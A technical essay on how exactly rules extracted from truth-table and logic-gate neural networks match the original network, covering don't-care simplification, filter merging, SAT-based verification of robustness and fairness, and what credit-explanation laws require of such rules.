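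Training therefore pushes the weights towards whole numbers, but that isn't always enough. A neuron with three weights of 1 needs a constant of −2 for AND or 0 for OR. If training leaves it at −1, the neuron outputs 1 whenever at least two of its three yes/no inputs are on, which is neither. Leandro's program then tries to rewrite it as a chain of two-input connectives and scores each attempt by

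λ = e⁻ᵐ

where m is the average absolute difference between the two outputs on a grid of inputs. One attempt is "(a OR b) AND c". With 0 and 1 as the only input values, it is wrong for one combination in eight, when a and b are on and c is off, so λ = e^(−0.125), or 0.88.

A λ of 1 means a perfect match on the grid. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, λ can't fall below 0.37 even if the formula is wrong everywhere, and a yes/no formula that is wrong half the time still scores 0.61. A truth table would avoid the approximation here, since it gives the exact rule "(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)".

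Leandro compared three training methods on six datasets, with ten trials each. Two of the methods always produce whole-number weights but often leave neurons that aren't connectives. The third, a second-order optimiser, reached whole-number weights in all ten trials on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark, but in none on breast cancer data. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised its number of successful trials on heart disease data from zero to nine. The neuron that does the adding always has two weights of 1, so it is an exact AND if its constant is −1 and an exact OR if its constant is 0. However, its inputs may still come from neurons that the program could only approximate.

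According to the paper, only one extracted formula needed no approximation. That formula, from MONK-3, is "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", and it is right on 97.2% of test cases. A five-variable heart disease formula in the same paper also seems to need no approximation, and its reported accuracy is 85%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the results table, which lists 60.0% for the same training method on this dataset, with no variation over ten trials.

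### Learning the rules first

Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid extraction with a program that first learns a Boolean circuit from examples and then builds a ReLU network that computes it.

In each round of learning, the program picks at most K input bits, choosing those whose flips most often change whether the current prediction is right. It makes a table of up to 2ᴷ rows for these bits, fills in each row by majority vote among the examples, and shortens the result to a DNF. The new DNF marks the inputs on which the prediction should be reversed. In the bank example, suppose the current rule is "approve if there is no past default", and it is wrong only about people with no past default, a low income and no guarantor. If a later round learns a rule for just those people, the combined circuit approves anyone who satisfies exactly one of the two rules, which matches the bank's network on all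 eight combinations.

A second program replaces each gate with a few neurons. If s of a gate's r inputs are on, then

AND = ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)
OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

With two inputs, the values for s = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 1 for AND and 0, 1, 1 for OR. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the whole network agrees with the circuit on every string of 0s and 1s, but they make no claim about inputs between 0 and 1.

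They suggest that engineers could use the finished network as a starting point for ordinary training, but warn that the proof may no longer hold afterward. Once the weights change, a group of neurons that used to compute AND may compute something else. The original circuit would then only approximate the network, and someone would have to measure its fidelity.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that the circuit's answers are correct. In one test, the function to learn depended on eight of 20 bits, and the program could read six bits per round. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs as training examples, the circuit was right only 91.8% of the time, while a conventionally trained ReLU network made no errors. In another test, with 15 bits and 1,000 examples, the program could read all eight relevant bits at once. The circuit scored 99.3% and the conventional network 72.7%. The functions were randomly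 generated, so it isn't clear which result is more typical of real data.

### What a limit on fan-in adds

Exact rules therefore don't require small filters, but limiting fan-in lets the designer calculate before training how much computation an exact reading will take. A network with 1,000 different filters of nine bits each takes 1,000 × 512 = 512,000 filter evaluations to tabulate, and doubling the number of filters only doubles the work. An ordinary network with 1,000 hidden neurons has an equivalent tree with up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, and it may be impossible to find the actual number without trying to build the tree. The circuits of Ghoukasian and Kratsios, like truth-table networks, remain practical to tabulate because no table has more than 2ᴷ rows.

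Reading the rules from the network takes little computation, partly because it leaves the network as separate small tables and a weighted vote. This kind of network can also encode Wurm's logic puzzle, with a three-bit table for each clause and a final vote that requires every clause to be true. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs "yes" is therefore still hard in the worst case, even though each of its rules has only three literals.

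## Where do models called exact stop being exact?

A truth-table network and its complete set of tables give the same answer for every string of bits. Complete tables make long rules, so researchers usually shorten the rules before anyone reads them. Shortening sometimes changes the answers only for bit strings that no real person could have, but it can also change the answers for real people. The rules and the network can also disagree because of parts of the network that are never converted to tables.

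### Combinations that cannot occur

The four-bit filter's rule for the last four facts in a person's record ends with a redundant literal, because nobody is born in two countries:

born in the UK AND NOT university AND NOT married AND NOT born in the US

Once Benamira and colleagues have marked the four rows with both birthplaces as don't-care rows, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm can give those rows whatever outputs make the formula shortest. It changes one of them from 0 to 1, and the last literal disappears:

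born in the UK AND NOT university AND NOT married

The two rules agree on all 12 rows that describe a possible person. On the four impossible rows, they agree three times:

| University | Married | Born in the US | Born in the UK | Original rule | Shortened rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

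Benamira and colleagues write that using the rules after this step is the same as using the network, which is true for every valid record but may not be for an invalid one. Suppose a company merges two databases that disagree about where a woman was born, and her record now lists both birthplaces. If she is unmarried and didn't go to university, she satisfies only the US rule in the original set. In the shortened set she also satisfies the UK rule, which adds a weight to the final vote and may change her prediction.

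Each don't-care row applies to only one position of the filter. When the filter covers the first four facts, its last two bits mean "married" and "born in the US", which are often both true. The program therefore has to shorten the rule separately for each position, and a single table no longer describes the filter at all of them.

Given which columns are alternatives to each other, a program can find many impossible combinations by itself, but it can't check whether the designer was right to treat those columns as alternatives. If the columns recorded citizenship instead of birthplace, a person could truthfully have a 1 in two of them, and a rule shortened in the same way would give some dual citizens a different answer from the network's.

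In their 2022 paper, Benamira and colleagues measured the effect of this step on its own. It cut a census model from 2,156 logic gates to 1,475 and a breast cancer model from 123 to 71, while accuracy stayed at 85.3% and 77.6%. Accuracy should stay the same if the test data contains no impossible records, since the two versions can differ only on such records.

### Combinations that have not occurred yet

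TT-Sparse goes further. Soegeng and colleagues treat every combination that is absent from a node's training data as a don't-care row, whether or not it could occur. They counted the literals in each node's formula with and without this step, averaging over 28 datasets and five training runs:

| Fan-in | Rows in the table | Literals without don't-care rows | Literals with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
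| 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 39% |
| 5 | 32 | 10.51 | 5.06 | 52% |
| 6 | 64 | 19.24 | 7.13 | 63% |

The saving grows with fan-in, probably because each extra bit doubles the number of rows while the number of training records stays the same, so more rows go unseen.

For example, if a TT-Sparse node computes the bank's loan rule, and last year's applicants included no low earner with a clean record and a guarantor, the program finds the right answer for that combination, "approve", but then discards it to make the rule two literals shorter. The result is the second analyst's rule, which would reject the first such person to apply.

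Soegeng and colleagues claim exact fidelity only "on the observed training distribution". Even this claim is slightly too strong, because the simplified rules match the network on the training records, but another sample from the same distribution may contain a combination that those records lack.

This can easily happen with a small dataset. The heart disease data has 918 patients, about 734 of them available for training. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular combination of signs, the chance that none of the 734 has it is 0.999⁷³⁴, or about 48%. The chance that at least one of the 184 test patients has it, which would reveal the gap, is only 17%. A hospital that then used the rules on 10,000 patients would see about ten people with that combination.

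An analyst can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result, to estimate how often new records will land on unseen rows. The chance that the next record shows a new combination is roughly the number of combinations seen exactly once, divided by the number of records. If five of a node's combinations appeared once among 734 patients, about 0.7% of new patients will reach one of its unseen rows. With 20 such nodes, up to 14% of patients could reach at least one unseen row. Many of their predictions would still match the network's, because the algorithm may choose the network's output for that row by chance, or the other rules may outweigh the difference.

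Some of the shortening in TT-Sparse is harmless. The system turns each number into four to six bits, each recording whether the number exceeds a threshold. Six thresholds for one feature allow only seven patterns, since a number that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds the lower ones. If a node read all six bits, 57 of its 64 rows would be impossible, and changing them would not affect any real input. The averages in the table don't separate these rows from rows that are possible but unseen, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 19.2 to 7.1 literals comes from changing the output for possible inputs. A safer program could change only the impossible rows, but its rules would be longer.

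Hardware engineers use the same trick and have measured its effect on new data. In *ReducedLUT*, Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024) compress networks made of lookup tables to take up less of a chip. They run the training data through the network, mark every table entry that no record reaches, and give those entries new values that make the tables easier to compress. Training accuracy can't change, because no training record uses the altered entries.

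One of their networks classifies particle jets from physics experiments. Each of its tables has three four-bit inputs and therefore 4,096 entries. When the researchers put random values in the entries that no training record had reached, test accuracy fell from 72.525% to 72.494%. The fall is tiny, but it shows that some test records reached those entries. More answers may have changed than the fall accounts for, since some random values will have corrected mistakes.

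By choosing values carefully, Cassidy and colleagues cut the number of physical tables on the chip to 2,895, from 3,299 with their best lossless compression. Test accuracy stayed at 72.525%, and across all their models it fell by at most 0.01 points. That should satisfy an engineer who wants a smaller chip, but anyone who wants the rules to explain each of the network's decisions would still need to know which records' predictions changed.

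Common sense is also less useful in the later layers of such a network. A person can tell that nobody is born in two countries, but not whether two hidden signals can both be on, because that depends on what the earlier layers compute. Searching the training data finds only the combinations that occur in it.

### Merging filters that mostly agree

TT-rules has a second way to shorten a model, which is to remove filters that are nearly copies of each other. Benamira and colleagues compare the truth tables of two filters. If a is the share of rows on which they agree, their correlation score is

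a, if a is at least ½
−(1 − a), if a is less than ½

Identical filters score 1 and exact opposites score −1. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0 for identical filters, but the text makes clear that the score should be 1.) When two filters score above 0.9 or below −0.9, the program deletes one and replaces its output with the other's output, or with the opposite of that output if the score is negative.

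Two nine-bit filters can differ on 51 of their 512 rows and still score above 0.9. The score gives every row equal weight, although a few rows may account for most of the people in the data. It also counts agreement on 0 as much as agreement on 1, so two rules that each output 1 on only a few rows get a high score. Suppose one filter outputs 1 only when its first five bits are all on, and another only when they are all off. Each outputs 1 on 16 rows, with no rows in common. But both output 0 on the other 480 rows, so they score 0.94, and the program merges them and uses one rule in place of the other.

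Benamira and colleagues report accuracy before and after both steps, don't-care rows and merging together:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Complexity before | Complexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.846 | 0.842 | 909 | 673 |
| Compas (rearrest) | 0.664 | 0.664 | 343 | 155 |
| Diabetes | 0.574 | 0.565 | about 22,000 | about 15,000 |

Don't-care rows for impossible combinations can't change the answer for a valid record, so merging probably caused the two losses in accuracy. The losses are small and similar in size to the variation between test folds, which is a good reason not to call either model better. But the models still aren't the same, because their accuracy can differ only if they disagree on some records. The optimised rules must disagree with the trained network on at least 0.4% of the census records and 0.9% of the diabetes records. They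 may also disagree on some Compas records, where gains and losses in accuracy could cancel out.

According to one of the paper's captions, the decision trees for a census model have the same output as the network. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because the trees come from the optimised rules, and the method doesn't guarantee that those match the network. The claim may still hold for this model if the program found nothing to merge or if someone removed the same filters from the network.

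In the same example, Benamira and colleagues also edited some of the rules by hand and added a new one, which raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. Such editing is useful, but the edited rules must differ from the network on at least 1% of the test records, so readers should not treat them as a description of it.

### The parts that are not tables

Some image models have an ordinary convolution layer with real-valued weights before the first tables. Benamira and colleagues use one in their model for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, such a layer raises the accuracy of their 12-bit model from 70.8% to 84.6%.

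Such a layer has too many possible inputs to list. A filter that reads a patch of nine colour pixels receives 27 numbers, and if each number has eight bits, there are 2²¹⁶ possible patches. The tables for the layers after it are still exact, but only as a function of the bits it produces. The rules can specify exactly what the network does when "first-layer filter 12 is on at this position", but whether the filter is on still depends on a weighted sum of pixel values. As with ERIC, one still has to run that layer to classify a photograph.

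The layer's arithmetic can also vary between machines. Computers round real numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a bit is 1 when the sum exceeds 0.6, the two orders produce different bits. Benamira and colleagues point out that rounding errors undermine the guarantees of programs that verify real-valued networks. A filter converted to a table avoids this problem because looking up a row involves no addition.

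Learned thresholds are safer, provided that someone writes them down accurately. In TT-rules, the network rescales each numerical feature x before turning it into a bit. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and two learned numbers γ and β, the bit is 1 when

γ(x − μ)/σ + β > 0

If γ is positive, this is the same as x > μ − βσ/γ. Suppose the mean is 10 years of education, the standard deviation is 2.5, γ is 1 and β is −0.392. The threshold is then 10.98 years. A person with exactly 11 years passes the test in the network, but fails the printed rule if someone rounds it to "more than 11 years". TT-Sparse fixes its thresholds before training, but careless rounding would cause the same problem there.

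Rounding can also affect the final vote. Benamira and colleagues store the final weights in one, four or eight bits, depending on the model. If the trained network already uses these coarse weights, the rules can use the same ones and the vote doesn't change. Rounding the weights after training is riskier. Suppose two rules each add 0.4 in favour of "yes" and a third adds 0.7 against it. The total is 0.1 in favour, so the answer is "yes". If the weights are rounded to whole numbers, the first two become 0 and the third becomes 1, so the answer changes to "no".

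A reader can work out how much rounding matters in a published model. The heart disease model of Soegeng and colleagues has six coefficients, printed to two decimal places. If they are rounded, each is off by at most 0.005, so a patient's total is off by at most 0.03. The printed rules then put every patient whose total is more than 0.03 from zero on the same side of the 50% line as the unrounded coefficients would.

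A sum of exactly zero needs a convention, and the choice can change a rule completely. In the birthplace filter, the input 0000 gives a sum of zero, and the published table counts this as 0. If a programmer wrote the step as "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero", the filter would output 1 for both 0000 and 0001. Those rows differ only in the last bit, so the rule would become

NOT university AND NOT married AND NOT born in the US

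It would no longer mention the UK at all. Any filter of this kind without a constant term gives zero when all its inputs are zero. Census records have a separate column for each country of birth, nearly all of them zero for any one person, so a filter may receive all-zero inputs very often. Soegeng and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining their step as strictly greater than zero.

Networks of soft logic gates, such as DiffLogicNet, learn a probability for each possible Boolean operator at each gate, so keeping only each gate's most likely operator after training can change the output.

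### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to deploy the simplified rules and retire the network. The bank would then make its decisions with the same rules it uses to explain them. Benamira and colleagues already describe their optimised rules as a model one can use for prediction.

The bank then has to treat the rules as a new model. The accuracy to report for the census model is 0.842, and any earlier test or proof about the network needs repeating on the rules. The rules also can't explain decisions that the network made before the switch. On unseen rows, the output now depends on what made the formula shortest. Soegeng and colleagues suggest that this simplification acts as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting noise. That may well be true on average, but it would do little for the low earner with a guarantor.

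The alternative is to keep the network and run an equivalence check. A solver looks for an input x that satisfies

valid(x) AND R(x) ≠ N(x)

where R is the simplified rules, N is the network and valid(x) is a precise statement of which inputs count. If no such x exists, the two models are equal on that domain. Benamira and colleagues use a check of the same form to look for small changes to an image that alter the network's answer. When the solver finds an example, they test it on the network.

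For the birthplace rule, the constraint is NOT (born in the US AND born in the UK). With it, the search finds no difference between the original filter and the shortened rule, while without it the search returns the unmarried person with no degree and two birthplaces. The bank must also reject or correct incoming records that break the constraint, because the proof doesn't cover them.

An equivalence check can detect a difference between the rules and the network, but it can't fix it. For the merged census model, the check should return a valid input that the rules and the network classify differently, because their accuracies differ. The bank could then undo that merge and try again, or deploy the rules.

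For rules that rely on unseen rows, the constraint could be that every node receives a combination from its training data. The rules match the network on all such records, including new ones, because the simplification did not change those rows. A program could check this for each applicant by looking up a few bits per node, and send the applicant to the original network or to a person if any node received a combination that was not in its training data. The short rules would still handle most applicants.

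### What to ask about an exactness claim

1. **Equal to what?** The answer could be the network as training left it, a pruned version, or only the part behind a floating-point layer. The reported accuracy should belong to the same version as the printed rules. In the TT-rules paper, the main comparison of predictive performance uses large models without optimisation, while the rule counts come from optimised ones.
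2. **On which domain?** "All inputs" might mean all bit strings, all valid records or all combinations in the training data. If the domain leaves anything out, someone should say what the system does when such an input arrives.
3. **After which simplifications?** Each one needs its own justification, including rounding and edits by hand. For the steps that change the tables, the guarantees are as follows:

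| Last step applied to the tables | Where the rules are sure to match the network's tables |
|---|---|
| Merging rows with Quine-McCluskey, no don't-care rows | Every bit string |
| Freeing impossible rows | Every valid record |
| Freeing all unseen rows | Records that give every node a combination from its training data |
| Merging correlated filters | Nowhere in general, without a further check |

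## What can an auditor or verifier prove from exact rules?

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether she went to university (E), whether she is married (M) and whether she was born in the US (B). It approves the applicant if at least two are true. An auditor fits a surrogate to the model's decisions and gets the rule "approve if E".

| E | M | Model if B = 0 | Model if B = 1 | Surrogate |
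|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The surrogate wrongly approves unmarried graduates born abroad and wrongly refuses married non-graduates born in the US. If these two groups make up 2% of applicants, its fidelity is 98%.

The auditor can prove that birthplace never affects the surrogate's decisions, because the rule doesn't mention it. But birthplace does affect the model's decision for everyone who has exactly one of E and M, and these people may be far more than the 2% of applicants on whom the surrogate and the model disagree. Suppose that another 30% are unmarried graduates born in the US and 20% are married non-graduates born abroad. The surrogate gives the model's answer for all of them, yet a different birthplace would reverse the model's decision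 in each case. Birthplace then decides the model's outcome for 52% of applicants, even though the surrogate has 98% fidelity and the auditor's proof about it is valid.

### When a proof carries over

If the rules give the same answer as the model on every input a claim covers, anything an auditor proves about the rules' answers is also true of the model's. For a claim about birthplace, those inputs include people who may never have applied. To check whether birthplace matters for a married woman from Mexico who is not a graduate, the auditor needs the model's answer for an otherwise identical woman born in the US. If someone shortened the rules by letting them give any answer for combinations absent from the training data, the rules may disagree with the model about the woman born in the US, and the proof may not hold for the model.

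Some rules that don't match the model exactly still support proofs about it in one direction. For example, the shortened NN2Rules list never approves anyone whom the network refuses, so a proof that the list approves everyone with a high income and a clean record also holds for the network. But a proof that the list refuses everyone with a past default doesn't show whether the network refuses them too.

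A proven limit on the error can also be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to get one for a "circuit", a subset of a network's components. The method combines the full network and a copy of it into one model with shared inputs, and holds the components outside the circuit at fixed values in the copy. A verifier then searches a stated region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If no such input exists, the circuit's error is at most δ everywhere in that region.

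Suppose a model approves applicants who score above zero, and a verifier has proved that a surrogate's score is always within 0.2 of the model's. If the surrogate scores everyone in some group above 0.2, the model must approve the whole group. If it scores one of them at 0.1, the model could approve or reject that applicant. A fidelity of 98% can't support this kind of argument, because it limits how many applicants the surrogate and the model disagree on but doesn't identify them.

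### How a solver proves a property

A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds yes/no values that make it true or proves that there are none. To check a property of a model, an auditor asks the solver to find a violation. In the notation of Benamira and colleagues, with x for the input and o for the output, the formula is

prec(x) AND DNN(x, o) AND NOT prop(o)

To check a property, an auditor can give a solver a formula with three parts. The first states which inputs are permitted, the second describes how the model turns an input into an output, and the third states that the property fails. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no permitted input violates the property. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a counterexample, which the auditor can confirm by running the model.

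The birthplace question needs two copies of the model, with the same E and M but different values of B. Let o₁ be the answer for the applicant born in the US and o₀ the answer for the one born abroad. The solver looks for a case where o₁ = 1 and o₀ = 0.

For the surrogate, both answers equal E, so o₁ = 1 requires E = 1 and o₀ = 0 requires E = 0. E can't have both values, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The same argument rules out the reverse case, where only the applicant born abroad is approved.

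The model approves an applicant born in the US if she is a graduate (E) or married (M), and an applicant born abroad only if she is both, so o₁ = E OR M and o₀ = E AND M. The solver returns E = 1 and M = 0, which give o₁ = 1 and o₀ = 0. The model therefore approves an unmarried graduate born in the US and refuses one born abroad.

If a problem has hundreds of variables, a modern solver assigns trial values to some of them and works out what those values imply. When it reaches a contradiction, it records which trial values caused the contradiction so that it never tries that combination again.

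Small truth tables help because they keep the formula short. Most solvers want an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals. A neuron in a binary network is a weighted sum with a threshold, which doesn't come in that form. Benamira and colleagues give the example

x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 3

and show five published ways to convert it. The shortest conversion uses four clauses and the longest more than 25, and most of them introduce extra variables. But there are only eight combinations to try, and only x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 breaks the inequality, since it gives 4. One clause is therefore enough:

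NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃

This shortcut isn't practical for the wide neurons of a binary network. In a truth-table network, only the final vote needs the longer conversion.

### Testing images against small changes

Researchers have mostly used this method to check robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't alter the model's answer. In a small example from Benamira and colleagues, the permitted change can flip only one black-and-white pixel. The first filter outputs 1 either way, but the second filter's output depends on the pixel, so the solver has only one unknown. The correct answer is class 0, and the solver checks whether the change could let class 1 or class 2 overtake it. Class 1 can't, but class 2 can, so the model is not robust on this image.

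Verified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and for which no permitted change alters its answer. At a noise level of 0.1, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. *Truth Table Net* compares nine-bit truth-table networks with a binary network from Jia and Rinard (2020), who wrote a special solver for that network.

| Images and noise | Truth-table network: verified | Ordinary accuracy | Seconds per image | Binary network: verified | Ordinary accuracy | Seconds per image |
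|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 98.33% | 0.012 | 91.68% | 97.46% | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.24% | 97.43% | 0.065 | 77.59% | 96.36% | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32.32% | 49.23% | 0.06 | 30.49% | 47.35% | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.08% | 31.13% | 0.04 | 22.55% | 35.00% | 0.178 |

On each dataset, the truth-table network has the higher verified accuracy at the lower noise level but falls behind at the higher one. Benamira and colleagues report a single evaluation run for each setting, so the differences of one or two points on CIFAR-10 may not mean much. They acknowledge that their networks do less well against strong noise and suggest addressing this with training methods designed for robustness.

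The evidence for the speed advantage seems stronger. Verification finished within the time limit on every image for both networks, but the truth-table network needed only a general-purpose solver. Benamira and colleagues tried nine such solvers on MNIST at the higher noise level, and the solving step took between 0.0008 and 0.0033 seconds. MiniSat, a standard solver, took 0.242 seconds on the binary network.

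A proof of robustness does not show that the network classifies an image correctly. On CIFAR-10 at the higher noise level, the truth-table network misclassifies about 69% of the photographs before anyone changes them. The proofs also cover only the images that the researchers checked. The solver checked every permitted change to each of those images, but the 95.12% figure is a measurement on a test set, and each new image needs its own check.

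### Comparing different networks

Verifiers also exist for ordinary ReLU networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, names α,β-CROWN as the leading example of complete verification by "branch and bound". Such a verifier calculates limits on the network's output over a region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether a property holds, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

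Benamira and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN's results on seven competition benchmarks with results for truth-table networks at the same noise levels. α,β-CROWN took an average of 96 seconds per image on MNIST and 175 seconds on CIFAR-10, and it timed out on 13% and 27% of images, respectively. The SAT solver took 0.06 and 0.14 seconds on the truth-table networks, with no timeouts.

The two programs checked different networks, so this doesn't show that the SAT solver is a better verifier. Benamira and colleagues say their method can't be compared directly with the competition entries. Someone who can choose the network can pick one that is quick to verify, but an auditor given an ordinary network still needs a tool like α,β-CROWN.

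Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It claims that checking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes two days with α,β-CROWN and 14 seconds with a truth-table network. At the average of 175 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN does take about two days, but at 0.14 seconds per image, the truth-table network takes 140 seconds. The abstract compares roughly 10 milliseconds with 100 seconds, a ratio of 10,000, while the average times give ratios of 1,250 and 1,600. On one benchmark, the text gives the truth-table network a seven-point lead in verified accuracy. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives the same lead as nine points, but the accuracies listed beside it, 38% and 23%, are 15 points apart. Truth-table networks are much faster to verify by any of these timings, but the averages are the safest to quote.

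### Claims about every input

Each image test covers the neighbourhood of one input, whereas the birthplace question covers all applicants at once. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translates global questions like this into SAT for networks of learned logic gates. The paper checks both robustness and fairness, and its datasets include Adult census, COMPAS and German credit records.

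A global robustness claim needs some restriction to be true, because any model that gives more than one answer will give different answers to some pair of neighbouring inputs. Kresse and colleagues therefore require a stable answer only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and they also restrict the search to validly encoded inputs. They allowed the solver up to eight hours, compared with fractions of a second for one image in the truth-table tests.

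The restriction to valid inputs matters a great deal for fairness. Census data has a column for each country of birth, so changing a person's birthplace means switching one column off and another on. If the query lets the solver switch a single column, it may compare a woman born in Mexico with one born nowhere or in two countries, and any difference it finds might occur only for such impossible inputs.

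An auditor may also want to know how many inputs violate a property. In the majority model, birthplace matters for four of the eight combinations. Programs called model counters can count such cases when there are too many combinations to list. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* presents a solver and an approximate counter built for binary networks. A count gives every combination equal weight, so the auditor can't read "half of all combinations" as "half of all applicants". In the example above, birthplace mattered for 52% of applicants, but that share could have been almost any figure, depending on how many applicants had each combination.

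Exact rules add much less when the question is about averages, such as whether a lender approves men and women at similar rates. To answer it, the auditor needs a representative set of applicants and can run the model on them without using the rules.

### Fairness queries can miss the point

A solver checks only the property an auditor specifies, which may not be the one that matters. For example, if a census model doesn't read the "race" columns, a solver can prove that changing them never changes the prediction. That proof doesn't cover other features that correlate with race, such as country of birth. Benamira and colleagues found rules in one of their census models that include birth in Colombia, the Dominican Republic or Ecuador, and they describe these conditions as a hidden rule about Latin Americans.

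The auditor could add a query about birthplace, but occupation, marital status and years of education may also correlate with race, and the list has no obvious end. A model that ignored everything correlated with race might have little left to use, so a person has to decide which influences are acceptable. Exact rules give that person a complete list of the features the model uses.

The same census model also used the conditions "Black" and "Asian" directly. When Benamira and colleagues deleted these two conditions but kept the birthplace conditions, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.28% to 82.43%.

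### Editing a rule

An engineer can change exact rules without retraining and work out whom the change affects. Benamira and colleagues demonstrate this on their small census model, which predicts a high income if a person's points total more than zero.

The trained model was right about 83.6% of test records. The researchers first edited its existing rules, setting the education threshold to 12 years and adding one occupation and one country of birth. They chose these edits on the training data, and test accuracy rose to 84.0%. They then wrote a new rule:

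age below 28 OR farmer OR handler/cleaner OR machinist OR (age above 60 AND statistical weight below 300,000)

This brought accuracy to 84.6%. On the same test set, a decision tree of depth 10 scored 84.4% and a random forest, which combines many trees, scored 85.1%. It isn't clear whether the researchers also chose the new rule without looking at test results. The rule uses a "statistical weight", a census sampling weight that Benamira and colleagues admit gives little information about an individual.

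The new rule presumably subtracts a point, since most of its conditions suggest a lower income. If so, it can change a prediction only for people who satisfy it and whose total was exactly one, because a total of two falls to one and remains a "yes". An engineer can list these people in a dataset before deploying the change, or use a solver to check whether the change could affect a particular group, such as married graduates over 60. Changing a weight deep inside an ordinary network can alter predictions for many kinds of input, and finding out which is usually much harder.

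Benamira and colleagues do not claim to automate this step. Their example shows only that a person can edit the rules by hand, and someone still had to think of a useful edit.

### Reasons for a single decision

The majority model and the surrogate both refuse a married non-graduate born abroad, with "no degree" as the surrogate's whole reason. An auditor can test that reason on the majority model by fixing E = 0 and using the solver to check whether any values of M and B lead to approval. Some do, because the model approves married non-graduates born in the US. If the auditor also fixes B = 0, no value of M leads to approval. Having no degree and being born abroad are therefore enough together to explain the refusal, but neither is enough alone.

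Some decisions have several explanations of this kind. If an applicant is a married graduate born in the US, any two of those facts guarantee approval, so there are three equally correct explanations. Exact rules let the lender find all three, but the lender still has to choose which to report.

Like the bank's second rule, which left out the guarantor, the surrogate omits one of the changes that would have reversed the refusal. This applicant would have got the loan with a degree or if they had been born in the US, and the birthplace condition is the one that should worry a regulator.

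### What the law asks of an explanation

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

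A notice based on the surrogate would have trouble meeting that standard. It would list the married non-graduate's lack of a degree but omit her birthplace, which the model also scored. The same Act forbids discrimination by national origin, so the omission would also hide a possible violation.

The commentary doesn't require lenders to use any particular method for selecting the reasons or to disclose their full scoring formula. The standard applies to the reasons for each refusal, so a lender could meet it without a global set of rules, as long as it can establish which factors counted in each case.

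In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

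Exact rules are well suited to that last task, but a printout of several hundred of them would probably fail for the same reason as the formula. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers certain high-risk systems once the relevant duties apply, also refers to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These provisions require a true account that a person can follow, not rules that match the model on every input. A set of exact rules may be true but too hard to follow.

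### What a proof about the rules leaves open

A proof applies to the model that the auditor examined, which may not be the one making decisions. With exact rules, she can test for a difference by applying the rules to a log of past decisions and comparing the results. A single mismatch shows that something is wrong. The lender may have updated the model, for example, or converted the records differently. With a surrogate of 98% fidelity, she would expect about 20 mismatches in 1,000 decisions even if nothing were wrong, so she could learn little from them.

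A perfect match is weaker evidence. If the rules reproduce 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, the mismatch rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and the lender could replace the model the next day. The auditor also needs some control over the software itself, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file to compare with that of the file in use.

The verified network must also use the same arithmetic as the deployed one. Before passing a truth-table network to the solver, Benamira and colleagues multiply the final layer's coefficients by 100 and round them to whole numbers. The proof therefore applies to the rounded network, and it covers the deployed one only if both use the same rounded coefficients or someone shows that rounding never changes an answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead verifies the network as a program that runs on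 the computer's limited-precision numbers.

Verifiers can have bugs. An auditor can detect a false counterexample by running the model on it, but can't check a claim that no counterexample exists this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore includes a test with known answers. Edoardo Manino, who designed the test, generated 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, and turned each into a ReLU network. The networks built from solvable formulas have counterexamples, so a verifier that calls one of them safe is wrong.

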